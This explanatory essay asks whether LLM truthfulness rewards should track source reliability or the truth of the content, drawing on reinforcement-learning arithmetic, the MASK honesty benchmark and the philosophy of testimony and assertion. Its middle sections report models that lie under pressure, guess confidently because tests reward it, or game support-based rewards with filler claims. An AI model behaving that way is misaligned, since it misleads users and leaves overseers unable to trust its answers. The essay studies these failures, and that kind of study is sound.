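# Should AI honesty training reward source reliability or the truth of the content?

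## Two things a truthfulness reward can track

In truthfulness training, developers try to make a language model's statements true by scoring its answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score can track either source reliability or content correctness. Source reliability is how often a source's claims of a given kind are true, and a score based on it depends on whether reliable documents support the answer. Content correctness is whether the claim itself is true, whoever made it. The two scores usually agree, since a reliable source is by definition usually right. They differ when a credible source errs or a disregarded one is right, and developers have to decide which score the model should favor in those cases.

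In 1921 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter concluded that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and at least 40 studies confirmed the figure before Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan showed in 1956 that the correct number is 46. Painter had noted in 1923 that the best cells showed only 46, according to *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015). Someone grading the statement "human cells have 48 chromosomes" in 1950 would have found many specialists who supported it. Grading it on truth would still have meant marking it false, although nobody in 1950 could have done that with much confidence.

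Each question has a matching reward. A support reward is a training signal that reinforces claims that reliable documents back, or at least do not contradict. A correctness reward reinforces answers that match a recorded right answer or an observed outcome. A railway station can illustrate every combination of source and claim. The departure board is nearly always right about platforms, and a fellow passenger who guesses from memory is usually wrong.

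| Source | Claim | Example | Support reward | Correctness reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | True | The board shows platform 3, and the train leaves from platform 3. | Pays | Pays |
| Reliable | False | The board shows platform 3, but staff have just moved the train to platform 5. | Pays | Does not pay |
| Unreliable | True | The passenger says platform 5 while the board shows 3, and the train leaves from 5. | Does not pay | Pays |
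| Unreliable | False | The passenger says platform 1, and the train leaves from 3. | Does not pay | Does not pay |

The policies disagree when the board is wrong or the passenger is right. Often both are true, as they are here and as they were with the chromosomes, and then a support reward rewards the false answer and not the true one. How much this matters depends on how often the board is wrong and how bad it is to miss the train.

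### How a reward changes a model

Pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, does not reward truth. Developers adjust the model's weights (the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another) so that it gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. The resulting model approximates what people write. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that such text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, and proves that a model would pick up errors even from flawless text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, we should expect the model to invent an answer for at least a fifth of birthdays. Pre-training on the biology books of 1950 would presumably have produced a model that wrongly says humans have 48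 chromosomes, because that was the number people wrote down.

Developers use rewards during post-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as giving a model positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones. In one common variety, the feedback comes from people's preferences among answers, which may track truth, good sourcing, or neither. Another uses "verifiable rewards" for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where correctness matters and a program can often check it.

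The step from feedback to changed behaviour is mechanical. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use a popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization, that works as follows. For each question the model generates a group of answers. Every answer receives a reward *r*, and the algorithm computes the answer's advantage:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

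The algorithm then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. A penalty term limits how far the model drifts from its starting point.

Suppose a model of 1950 answers the chromosome question eight times, with "48" six times and "46" twice. Under a support reward, each "48" earns 1 and each "46" earns 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each "48" has an advantage of +0.58 and each "46" has one of −1.73. A correctness reward based on the modern number, 46, reverses the rewards, so each "46" has an advantage of +1.73 and each "48" has one of −0.58. The same eight answers therefore train the model toward "48" under the support reward and toward "46" under the correctness reward.

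If all eight answers had been "48", every reward would equal the mean and neither policy would change anything. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide likewise says that a model that never succeeds at a task cannot improve at it through this kind of training. A correctness reward can therefore strengthen an unpopular true answer only if the model sometimes gives that answer.

This arithmetic needs a number for every answer, and a training run produces far more answers than people could mark. Developers therefore use a grader, which is a program or a second model that marks the answers. The graders in OpenAI's *Graders* guide compare a model's answer with a reference answer and return a grade between 0 and 1. (In a later version of the guide, OpenAI announces that it is phasing them out of its testing and fine-tuning services.) A set of reference answers is an answer key, and a grader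 that uses one supplies a correctness reward to the extent that the key is right. Chen and colleagues built a support reward instead. Their system retrieves passages from a store of documents that they treat as reliable, and a second language model looks for contradictions between the passages and the answer. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise, so a claim that the passages don't address doesn't lower the reward.

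Evaluation can use the same graders. The tester runs the model on a set of questions and averages the grades without changing the weights. The results still affect later models, because developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Released models will therefore tend to behave in whatever way the grader favours. Kalai and colleagues blame this for some of models' confident guessing. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for abstention (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know"), so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that abstains when uncertain.

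### Honest, truthful and undeluded

People often describe the goal of such training as honesty, which is a separate property again. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three terms by relating what a system states, what it believes and what is true. For every statement S:

- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true. ∀S (states(S) ⇒ true(S))
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, then S is true. ∀S (believes(S) ⇒ true(S))
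- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S. ∀S (states(S) ⇒ believes(S))

Under the strict definitions, a system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. Evans and colleagues also call a system truthful if it only rarely states falsehoods, since almost no system could make many statements without an error, but they call a system honest only if it is completely honest. A system that never states or believes anything meets all three definitions, so a developer also has to reward useful answers.

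None of these formulas includes provenance, meaning the person, document or institution that asserts a claim. A fourth could describe a system that perfectly satisfies a support reward: if the system states S, then reliable sources back S. Such a system is truthful only if everything it takes from those sources is true. The sources' accuracy has the same role here as freedom from delusion has for an honest system.

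An honest speaker can say something false. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of football linesmen who do their best to report whether a player is offside but sometimes make mistakes and mislead even a capable referee. The misled referee is honest because he announces what he believes, but his call is false. His own judgment was sound, and the error came from a linesman he had good reason to trust. A language model that had learned from 1950 textbooks and answered "48" would be in a similar position, if it can be said to have beliefs.

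A statement can also be dishonest without being false. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward borrow an example of this in *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026). John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, that week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her reply is true, but she had a date with him the night before.

### Why "honesty training" often means training for truth

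To reward honesty in the strict sense, a grader would have to compare a model's statement with what the model believes, which is hard to determine. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), researchers can sometimes determine from a model's internal workings what it assesses to be true, but where they cannot, honesty is "operationally undefined". A grader can check whether a statement is true without knowing what the model believes.

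Partly for that reason, Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the target, in practice through a standard against negligent falsehoods (statements unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have known this). They also worry that, under a pure honesty rule, a model rewarded both for honesty and for some convenient falsehood could earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. And a large system might resemble a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know to be untrue, so that no identifiable part of it has lied. The choice of target is still in dispute. In a 2025 defence of honesty, the philosopher Laskowski argues that honest AI systems are aligned ones, a conclusion that Nejati-Mehr and colleagues cite but reject.

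Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests of "honesty" in fact measure accuracy, so a model can appear more honest just by knowing more. In their own test, they first put a model in a situation that pressures it to make a false statement about some fact. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms to establish what the model believes, and count the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models are now old, but the two measures still diverge in newer ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 puts factual questions and the MASK test under a single heading, "Honesty and hallucinations", but gives the results separately. Mythos 5.1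 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, yet its net score on factual questions was higher than that of every other Claude model except Mythos 5, which it roughly matched.

Strict honesty does not require a choice between sources and facts, because the grader only has to compare the model's statement with its belief. If developers aim for truthfulness instead, they need something outside the model to grade against, and the word does not specify what that should be. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for instance, defines truthfulness as alignment with "either world knowledge or contextual sources", which covers both policies. Either reward can also reinforce dishonesty. A model that has worked out that the number is 46 but answers "48" because that is the figure in the textbooks gets the support reward, and a model that believes the number is 48 but answers "46" as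 a guess gets the correctness reward.

### The short case for each policy

The case for rewarding support is mainly that graders can check it. Comparing an answer with a stack of documents takes a search tool and a competent reader, and it works for open-ended questions that have no recorded answer. Rewarding support also seems to improve correctness. Chen and colleagues report that their support reward cut the rate of false claims in long answers by 39.3%. That figure deserves some caution because they identified false claims by consulting retrieved documents again, which makes the measure similar to the reward. Their short-answer results are better evidence because they graded those against recorded answers. Wrong answers fell by 44.4% on PopQA, a test of factual recall, and by 21.7% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Much of the gain came from models declining to answer, but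 they mostly kept their accuracy when instructed to give a best guess.

The case for rewarding correctness starts with what users want. Someone who asks how many chromosomes humans have wants the number, and cares about the literature only as a way to get it. Chen and colleagues themselves call their reward a proxy for true factual correctness, and training can raise a proxy without improving its target. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examines a reward that depends mainly on how many of an answer's claims have support. That reward rose with the number of filler claims, which are well supported but don't address the question. This supports rewarding correctness less than it might seem to, because a reward that counted true claims would also rise with filler.

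A correctness reward also depends on where its answer key comes from. Anyone writing a key in 1950 would have looked up the number of human chromosomes and put down 48, and a correctness reward using that key would have trained the same model as a support reward. Evans and colleagues concede that evaluators can be wrong even on questions that look settled. In practice, the two rewards differ only when the grader gets the right answer from somewhere other than the usual sources, such as a fresh count under a better microscope or the outcome of a forecast event.

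## What philosophers say about learning from another's word

Most people who believe that humans have 46 chromosomes have never counted them, but learned the number from a teacher or a textbook. Philosophers call this testimony, a term they use for any learning from what another person says or writes, not just in court. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, the main questions are when such beliefs are justified and when they amount to knowledge. Roughly, a belief is justified if the believer has good enough grounds for it. A justified belief can still fall short of knowledge because it can be false.

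Few philosophers doubt that people can learn from testimony. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, wrote of reasoning from testimony that "there is no species of reasoning more common, more useful". Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, quotes the line and adds that much of the debate is about how and when people learn from others.

### When to trust a speaker

Reductionists think a listener needs independent grounds for trusting a speaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines reductionism as the view that a listener may believe a statement only if she has positive reasons to think it reliable, those reasons do not ultimately rest on more testimony, and she has no unanswered reason to think the statement false. Suppose a friend says he has a new puppy. The listener hears him say it, remembers that he has usually been right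 about such things, and infers that there is a puppy. Her justification comes from perception, memory and inference, so testimony "reduces" to sources of knowledge that everyone already accepts. The view goes back at least to Hume, and Elizabeth Fricker has defended versions of it since the 1980s.

They argue mainly that any weaker requirement would excuse gullibility. If listeners needed no reason to trust a speaker, someone could rightly believe an anonymous blogger on any subject, as long as she knew nothing against him.

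The main objection is that almost nobody has the independent grounds. C. A. J. Coady argued in 1992 that people check testimony mostly with more testimony. To find out whether Alice usually tells the truth, a listener might ask Bill, but then she needs Carly to vouch for Bill, and the chain either never ends or comes back to Alice. People also don't have time to confirm more than a small fraction of what they have heard about history or medicine.

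Fricker requires only that the listener have reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, without having to show that people in general are reliable. That fits the fact that most people are reliable about their own taste in music and less so about politics. Her requirement may still be too demanding. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without having checked their parents' record, and a traveller in a strange country seems entitled to believe a passer-by who says that the hotel is three blocks away. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, tentatively suggests that small children have more evidence than the critics suppose. A child who hears someone talk about the cat can usually see the cat, and can see that the speaker is looking at it too, so she often observes people talking about things they are in a position to know.

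Anti-reductionists, including Coady and the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, hold that a listener may believe what someone says unless she has a reason for doubt that she cannot answer. Reid argues mainly by analogy with perception. He holds that people have a reason to rely on one another's word that parallels their reason to rely on their eyes, because God or nature has made them inclined to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker deserves suspicion. Anti-reductionism also avoids Coady's regress, since nobody has to establish a speaker's reliability before learning from him.

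The main objection to default trust is again gullibility. Jennifer Lackey's *Learning From Words* (2008) describes someone who sees aliens from another planet drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report and no reason to trust it. If default trust were enough, she would be justified in believing it. This case is harder for anti-reductionists than the passer-by is for reductionists, because a traveller who trusts a stranger's directions already knows a good deal about strangers and directions, while the finder knows nothing about what aliens write in notebooks.

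Reductionists and anti-reductionists disagree less once the listener knows something about the speaker. Goldman imagines a listener sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic. Believing the descriptions seems fine until the listener opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Both camps would then stop believing the speaker, the reductionist because the listener no longer has positive reasons for belief, and the anti-reductionist because he now has a reason for doubt.

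Lackey combines the two views. She requires the listener to have some positive reasons, though weaker ones than reductionists want, and she also requires the speaker to actually be reliable. The second condition is contentious. In one of her examples, Fred's friend Helen, who is normally reliable, wrongly tells him that Lucy is a trustworthy expert on birds. Fred believes what Lucy then says about wingspans. Lackey denies that his belief is justified. Zimmerman (2008), in a review of *Learning from Words*, objects that anyone would have trusted Lucy after such a recommendation, and that if Fred is wrong, it is not his fault. Lackey and Zimmerman agree about the facts but disagree about whether justification depends on how reliable the source looked to Fred or on how reliable she was. The same question comes up again over what a speaker may say.

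### A teacher who does not believe her lesson

Lackey's best-known case concerns a speaker who says something true without believing it. Stella is a creationist who teaches fourth-grade biology. She has read the textbooks on evolution and recognises that the evidence favours it, but her faith keeps her from believing it. She thinks her religious beliefs have no place in her lessons, so she tells her pupils that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, and they believe her.

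Lackey argues that the pupils now know this. If she is right, they have learned something from Stella that Stella doesn't know, since she doesn't believe it and knowledge requires belief. That contradicts a popular view that speakers can pass on only knowledge they already have. Lackey concludes that people learn from one another's words rather than one another's beliefs. As Zimmerman puts it, only Stella's reliability as a speaker matters, however unreliable she is as a believer.

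Stella's case bears directly on a system that repeats sources. A language model's statements can be reliable whether or not it believes anything, so we can ask whether people can learn from it without settling that question. Their reliability depends on the sources and on how faithfully the system repeats them. If the textbooks are right 95% of the time and Stella repeats them accurately 98% of the time, about 93% of her lessons will be both faithful and true. Her own opinions about human origins, which would have misled the children, don't affect that figure. A support reward would train a model toward Stella's policy, which works very well in her classroom.

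Stella's policy works because the textbooks are right. In 1950, she would have taught the textbooks' mistaken figure of 48 human chromosomes even if she had privately concluded that it was wrong. A speaker who relies on sources this way leaves out her good judgments along with her bad ones. Stella is also dishonest in the strict sense, so a reward for strict honesty would train a model away from her policy even when it teaches children the truth.

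Zimmerman accepts that the pupils learn from Stella but doubts that speakers' beliefs matter as little as Lackey says. If the children found out that their teacher rejects what she teaches and asked her why, some might come to share her reasons, which suggests that they had trusted her partly because they assumed she believed it. He adds that people who say things they don't believe are usually liars or flatterers, and conscientious teachers like Stella are rare. A listener who learns that a speaker disbelieves her own statement therefore has good reason to be wary. This seems right as advice about people, but it doesn't undermine Lackey's case, because the speaker's belief is being used as evidence of whether the statement is reliable, and in Stella's case that evidence is misleading.

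Another of Lackey's characters, Quinn, shows a limit on learning by repetition. Quinn is so infatuated with his friend Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said, whatever the evidence against it. Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, and Quinn believes him. Lackey denies that Quinn knows this, even though Kevin does, because Quinn would have believed the opposite just as readily. A system that would repeat anything from a favoured source is in Quinn's position, whereas Stella at least chose textbooks that the evidence supports.

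### A novice facing two experts

Default trust does not help when two speakers contradict each other, because the listener cannot believe both. Goldman asks what a novice can do when two supposed experts disagree. The novice has no opinions about the field that she trusts enough to use, and she will not become an expert before she has to decide. A juror who hears rival scientific witnesses is in roughly this position. The philosopher John Hardwig had described a layperson's reliance on experts as necessarily blind, but Goldman thinks novices can sometimes do better, and he lists five kinds of evidence they might use.

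| Evidence | What the novice looks at | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | The case each expert makes for her own view and against her rival's | The argument itself, if the novice can assess it; otherwise the source |
| Agreement | How many other experts take each side | The source |
| Appraisals | Other experts' ratings, including degrees and accreditation | The source |
| Interests and biases | Whether an expert gains from giving a particular answer | The source |
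| Track record | How often each expert has been right before | The source, though someone must first check past claims |

Only the arguments can bear directly on the disputed claim, and novices often cannot use them that way. Many of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. She also has trouble judging how strongly the premises support the conclusion. But she can watch how the experts respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every piece of evidence the other offers, and the other never offers a rebuttal in return, the novice may infer that the first expert knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, and it uses the argument as evidence about the person who gave it. This is risky because well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

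Goldman argues that counting experts is often less safe than it looks. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no support to his claim, since they would have agreed whether he was right or wrong. Goldman proves this with a short probability calculation, which also covers followers who agree only some of the time, provided they are just as likely to accept a false belief as a true one. A second expert adds support only if she had some chance of catching the first one's mistake, for example by running her own experiment or looking for flaws in his. By this standard, how much support the 40 or more studies gave to the count of 48 human chromosomes depends on how far each one could have come out differently. If the people counting knew which number to expect, the studies gave less support than 40 separate counts would have.

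David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle holds in general. He argues that the formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing. The guru example might mislead because, if followers choose their guru carefully, a thousand sensible people choosing the same one is some evidence in his favor, even if they copy him slavishly afterwards. A weaker practical lesson still holds, that a novice needs to know how the agreement came about before she counts it as evidence.

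Credentials have a similar weakness, because examiners award them to people who have mastered the examiners' methods and accepted their basic claims. A novice can more easily find evidence of bias. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But if a whole field shares a bias, the novice will have trouble finding anyone without it for comparison.

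Goldman thinks that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. Judging it seems to require knowing which of the expert's past answers were right, which the novice doesn't know. Goldman answers that a claim can be esoteric at one time and easy to check at another. Hardly anyone alive today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there that day will be able to tell. If a forecaster keeps getting such things right, novices can conclude that she knows something they don't. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs work. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can extend some trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

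This is probably the most useful part of Goldman's paper for choosing between rewards, because it connects source reliability to content correctness. Nobody can know that a source is reliable until someone has checked some of its claims against the world. A support reward relies on earlier checks, perhaps on other questions, while a correctness reward needs a check on the question at hand. Where nobody can make that check yet, the grader is also a novice and has to judge the answer by its source.

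### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Philosophers disagree about what should happen to a novice's own thoughts on a question once he has found a real authority. On the pre-emption view, which Linda Zagzebski defended in 2012, the authority's word replaces the novice's other reasons. If a botanist who studies poison oak says that a plant is poison oak, her word becomes his only reason for believing it, and whatever he had noticed about the leaves no longer counts for or against. Constantin and Grundmann defended a version of the view in 2020. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its defenders use it to explain how an authority differs from a neighbour who knows a little about plants, since only the authority's word replaces the novice's other reasons.

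A numerical example makes the view more attractive. Suppose a doctor gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, a patient gets 60 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. We should expect them to disagree on 42 questions, with the doctor right on 36 and the patient right on 6. A patient who always defers gets 90 right. To do better, he has to overrule the doctor on more questions from the 6 than from the 36, and people who know little about medicine are unlikely to be good at telling them apart.

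The rival view is that the listener should treat the authority's word as a very strong reason and add it to the reasons she already has. Lackey and Katherine Dormandy both defended this view in 2018. Lackey objects that pre-emption leaves a listener unprotected when an authority says something monstrous. For example, a pastor whom a parishioner has found reliable might tell her that women are inherently inferior to men. If his word replaces her own reasons, nothing she knows about women counts against the claim, and she is justified in believing him. A defender of pre-emption could answer that the pastor has no authority on that subject. But then the parishioner needs a way to tell where his authority stops, and the absurdity of his claim is surely one of her best clues.

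In most cases the two views recommend the same belief, because a reason as strong as an expert's word will usually outweigh a novice's doubts. They differ when the listener's own evidence is good. For example, a student in 1950 might prepare a very clear slide and count 46 chromosomes when her textbook gives 48. If she lets the textbook pre-empt her count, she writes down 48 and her observation has no further effect. If she adds the count to her other reasons, she may well still write 48, but she keeps the count as evidence, and ten more clear slides might change her answer. Pre-emption therefore favours a support reward that ignores any contrary evidence the model has. The additive view favours a reward under which strong evidence about the claim can outweigh a source, so a model can sometimes earn the reward for disagreeing with the textbook.

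### Three rules for saying something

So far the question has been what a listener should believe. A model that answers questions is also a speaker, and philosophers have a separate debate about when a speaker may properly assert something, that is, claim that it is so. Timothy Williamson started the current round of it in the 1990s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, by proposing that a single rule governs assertion: one must assert *p* only if *p* has a certain property. The dispute is over what the property is. Three of the candidates are:

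- Truth. Assert *p* only if *p* is true. Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, argues that a rule requiring truth explains the evidence better than one requiring knowledge.
- Knowledge. Assert *p* only if you know *p*. This is Williamson's own rule.
- Reasonable belief. Assert *p* only if it is reasonable for you to believe *p*. Lackey (2007), in *Norms of Assertion*, calls it the Reasonable to Believe Norm. It does not require the speaker to hold the belief, so Stella complies with it.

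A statement's truth can differ from the reliability of its source. A traveller at a railway station asks which platform her train leaves from. A man who has no idea guesses "platform 5" and happens to be right, so his answer is true but has no reliable source. If a woman instead tells her "platform 3" after reading it on the departure board, but staff have just moved the train to platform 5, her answer is well sourced but false.

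| Rule | Lucky true guess | Well-sourced falsehood | Reward it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (Weiner) | Proper | Improper | Correctness |
| Knowledge (Williamson) | Improper | Improper | One that requires both correctness and support |
| Reasonable belief (Lackey) | Improper | Proper | Support |

The truth rule seems to give the wrong verdict in both cases. Most people would say that the woman did nothing wrong and that the man shouldn't have answered. The rule's defenders reply with Keith DeRose's distinction between primary and secondary propriety. An assertion has primary propriety if it meets the rule, and secondary propriety if the speaker reasonably thinks it does. On this account, the woman broke the rule but deserves no blame, and the man kept it but deserves no praise. Critics object that if people care whether the speaker had good reason to think she was following the rule,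 then the rule itself should be about good reasons.

Williamson's main evidence for the knowledge rule comes from things that sound odd to say. "It is raining, but I don't know that it is raining" could easily be true, yet nobody could properly assert it. It also seems wrong to tell a friend "your ticket did not win" in a million-ticket lottery when neither of you has heard the result, although the chance of being right is 99.9999%. The knowledge rule explains both cases, since the speaker doesn't know what she is asserting. Defenders of the reasonable belief rule say that it can explain them equally well. People also often respond to an assertion by asking "How do you know that?", which Williamson takes to presuppose that speakers should know what they assert. But people also ask "Are you sure?", and by the same reasoning that would mean speakers may assert only what they are certain of.

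Lackey's best argument is the case of Stella, for whom it seems proper to teach evolution even though she neither knows nor believes it. The reasonable-belief rule's weakness is that it permits falsehoods the speaker had good reason to believe. Neri Marsili suggests that truth is the aim of assertion but not its rule, so a false assertion can still be proper, just as an archer can shoot properly and still miss. (The archer comparison is not Marsili's.) Other philosophers add that how much support a speaker needs depends on what is at risk. A vague memory may be enough to say "There is no cheese in this curry" if the guest mildly dislikes cheese, but not if she could die from eating it.

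Experimenters have tried to settle the question by asking ordinary people. Turri's *Objections and Replies* describes studies in which participants read about Maria, who owns too many watches to remember and keeps a very accurate inventory. A guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Nearly everyone said Maria should tell the guest she has one when the inventory was right, but the great majority said she should not when it was wrong. Turri concludes that assertion requires truth and, in his view, knowledge.

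Later experiments suggest the opposite. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Reuter and Brössel (2019) noted that Maria knows her inventory is sometimes wrong, and that Turri had asked what she *should* say rather than what she was permitted to say. When they changed both details, most participants approved of the false assertion. Markus Kneer got similar results in 2017 and found in 2021 that they were stable across cultures. Marsili and Wiegmann (2021) traced the conflicting results to the word "should", which can mean either what would achieve Maria's goal of telling her guest the truth or what she is obliged to do. When they specified obligation, people's answers overwhelmingly fitted a rule that doesn't require truth.

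Turri has a reply to at least part of this. He compares false assertions with other innocent mistakes. In one example, Brenda enters a baking contest that allows only natural sugar and unknowingly uses artificial sweetener from a mislabelled packet. Nearly everyone agrees that she deserves no criticism, but about half also deny that she broke the rules, even though she did. When Turri asked whether she *unintentionally* broke them, everyone said yes. He thinks people deny the breach to avoid blaming her, and that they excuse false assertions in the same way. This explains well why some people call an honest mistake proper, but it explains less of Marsili and Wiegmann's results. The recent evidence as a whole favours something like Lackey's rule, though not decisively.

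Much of the sympathy for the woman at the station comes from the thought that blaming her would be unfair. Developers use rewards to improve a model's later answers, so that sympathy is not enough reason to choose a support reward. A single penalty for trusting the departure board would push the model toward trusting boards less, which would be a mistake if boards are right 99 times in 100. But the other 99 trips would push it back, so a correctness reward that covered all of them would still train the model to follow the board. The same reasoning applies to lucky guesses. The man at the station would earn a correctness reward this time, but if wrong answers carried a penalty, he would lose more than he gained by guessing every day.

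The rules also help distinguish between support rewards. Chen and colleagues reward any claim that their retrieved passages don't contradict, so they would reward the man's guess if no passage mentioned platforms. That is close to the anti-reductionist's default trust. Lackey's rule is stricter and would exclude the guess, because the man has no positive reason for his answer. A reward based on her rule would go only to claims that a reliable document supports.

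Williamson's rule is the hardest to turn into a reward. A developer could reward only answers that are correct and well supported, which would exclude both the man's guess and the woman's falsehood. Some answers that passed still wouldn't be knowledge. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg describes a normally reliable speaker, Fred (not the Fred in Lackey's example), who for once makes something up. He tells Wilma that Barney has been at a conference all day, which happens to be true. Wilma's belief is true and comes from a reliable source, but Goldberg argues that she doesn't know where Barney was, because Fred didn't know either. To catch such cases, a grader would have to find out how the source came by the claim. Because knowledge includes belief, it would also have to find out whether the model believes its answer.

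## How source and content combine in one probability

The student who counts 46 chromosomes when her textbook gives 48 has both a source and her own evidence about the claim. Bayes' rule gives an exact way to combine the two, using three numbers. The prior, p, is the probability that the claim is true before anyone hears from the source. The other two describe the source, which reports the claim with probability h if the claim is true and f if it is false.

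Suppose a strong source, with h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, considers 1,000 implausible claims, of which only 10 are true. It reports 9 of the 10 true claims and 99 of the 990 false ones. Of its 108 reports, 9 are true, so a listener who hears one of them should give it a probability of about 8%. The same counting works for any numbers. A share ph of the claims is true and reported, and a share (1 − p)f is false and reported, so

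probability of the claim after the report = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

A weak source, with h = 0.6 and f = 0.4, might instead report a plausible claim, with p = 0.9. The formula gives 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. This report is far more likely to be true than the strong source's, although the strong source did more to change the listener's mind. The likelihood ratio, h/f, measures that effect, because each report multiplies the odds on a claim by this ratio, which is 9 for the strong source and only 1.5 for the weak one. A claim that starts at 1% becomes more likely true than false only if the source's likelihood ratio is above 99.

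A listener who judged only by the source, and so started every claim at 50%, would give the strong source's report 90% and the weak source's report 60%, which is the wrong order. One who ignored sources would stay at 1% and 90%, and would miss an eightfold rise in the probability of the first claim. The source is evidence about the content, so an ideal reasoner uses both. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, point out that if h and f are known, Bayes' rule minimises the expected squared error of a person's beliefs. (Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so nobody can expect to do better by reporting a probability other than her real one.)

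This seems to count against the pre-emption view, since a novice who lets an authority's word replace all her own reasons roughly gives every claim a starting probability of 50%. But a good expert has usually considered how implausible a claim is before making it. If she rarely makes implausible claims that are false, her f for such claims is much lower than 0.1. With f = 0.001, the probability of the 1% claim rises to about 90%.

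f also depends on how many ways there are to be wrong. Suppose a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets, and it prints the right number 99% of the time. The prior for any one number is one in a million, yet readers are right to believe the paper. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 999,999 numbers, the chance that it prints this particular number wrongly is about one in a hundred million, and the formula gives 99%.

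A single reliability score can mislead. Source reliability, meaning how often a source's claims are true, is a result of the formula, not an input. The strong source's claims are true 90% of the time when half the claims it considers are true, but only 8% of the time when 1% are. A support reward that gives each source one score will tend to over-reward a source's strangest claims, unless the source checks those more carefully than the rest.

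### Three sources, or one source three times

If several sources report the same claim and their errors are independent, the listener can apply the formula once for each source. Three weak sources, each multiplying the odds by 1.5, raise the claim's probability from 50% to about 77%. If the second and third copied the first, they would have repeated the claim whether it was true or false, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 60%, where it was after the first report.

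Partial copying gives a probability between those for one source and for three independent sources. If the two copiers take 80% of their reports from the first source and work out the rest for themselves, the probability is about 62%, much closer to the figure for one source.

These gaps grow quickly with the number of reports. Forty independent weak sources would raise a claim from 50% to odds of about 11 million to one, but forty copies of one weak source would raise it only to 60%. Goldman's guru with a thousand followers is an example of copying, and the 40 or more chromosome studies may partly have been another. A support reward that counts the documents behind a claim will overrate the claim if many of them are copies. Researchers have tested whether language models make the same mistake.

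### Where the numbers come from

There are two basic ways to learn h and f. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow illustrate the first with a new pregnancy test. Before selling it, the maker tries it on many women, waits to see who is pregnant, and counts how often the test was positive among those who were pregnant and among those who weren't. These two proportions are estimates of h and f, and the estimates improve as more women are tested.

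This method needs enough outcomes that people can check. A court hears a witness speak about one crime, probably once. It can use indirect evidence, such as ways of speaking that went with lying in other cases, but somebody must have checked whether those speakers lied. von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, add that the method treats the outcomes as completely certain. Strictly, people observe only a belly and later a baby, not the pregnancy itself, and one could ask what justifies trusting those observations, then what justifies that answer, without end. They accept that the method works in practice. Still, a correctness reward has the same problem, because it treats the answer key as the outcome.

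The second way is to judge a source by whether it agrees with what one already believes. If a stranger says that the Earth is flat, a listener might raise her probability for a flat Earth slightly and lower her opinion of the stranger a lot. People seem to do something like this. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* reports experiments in which participants rated a source as more reliable after it made a claim they expected.

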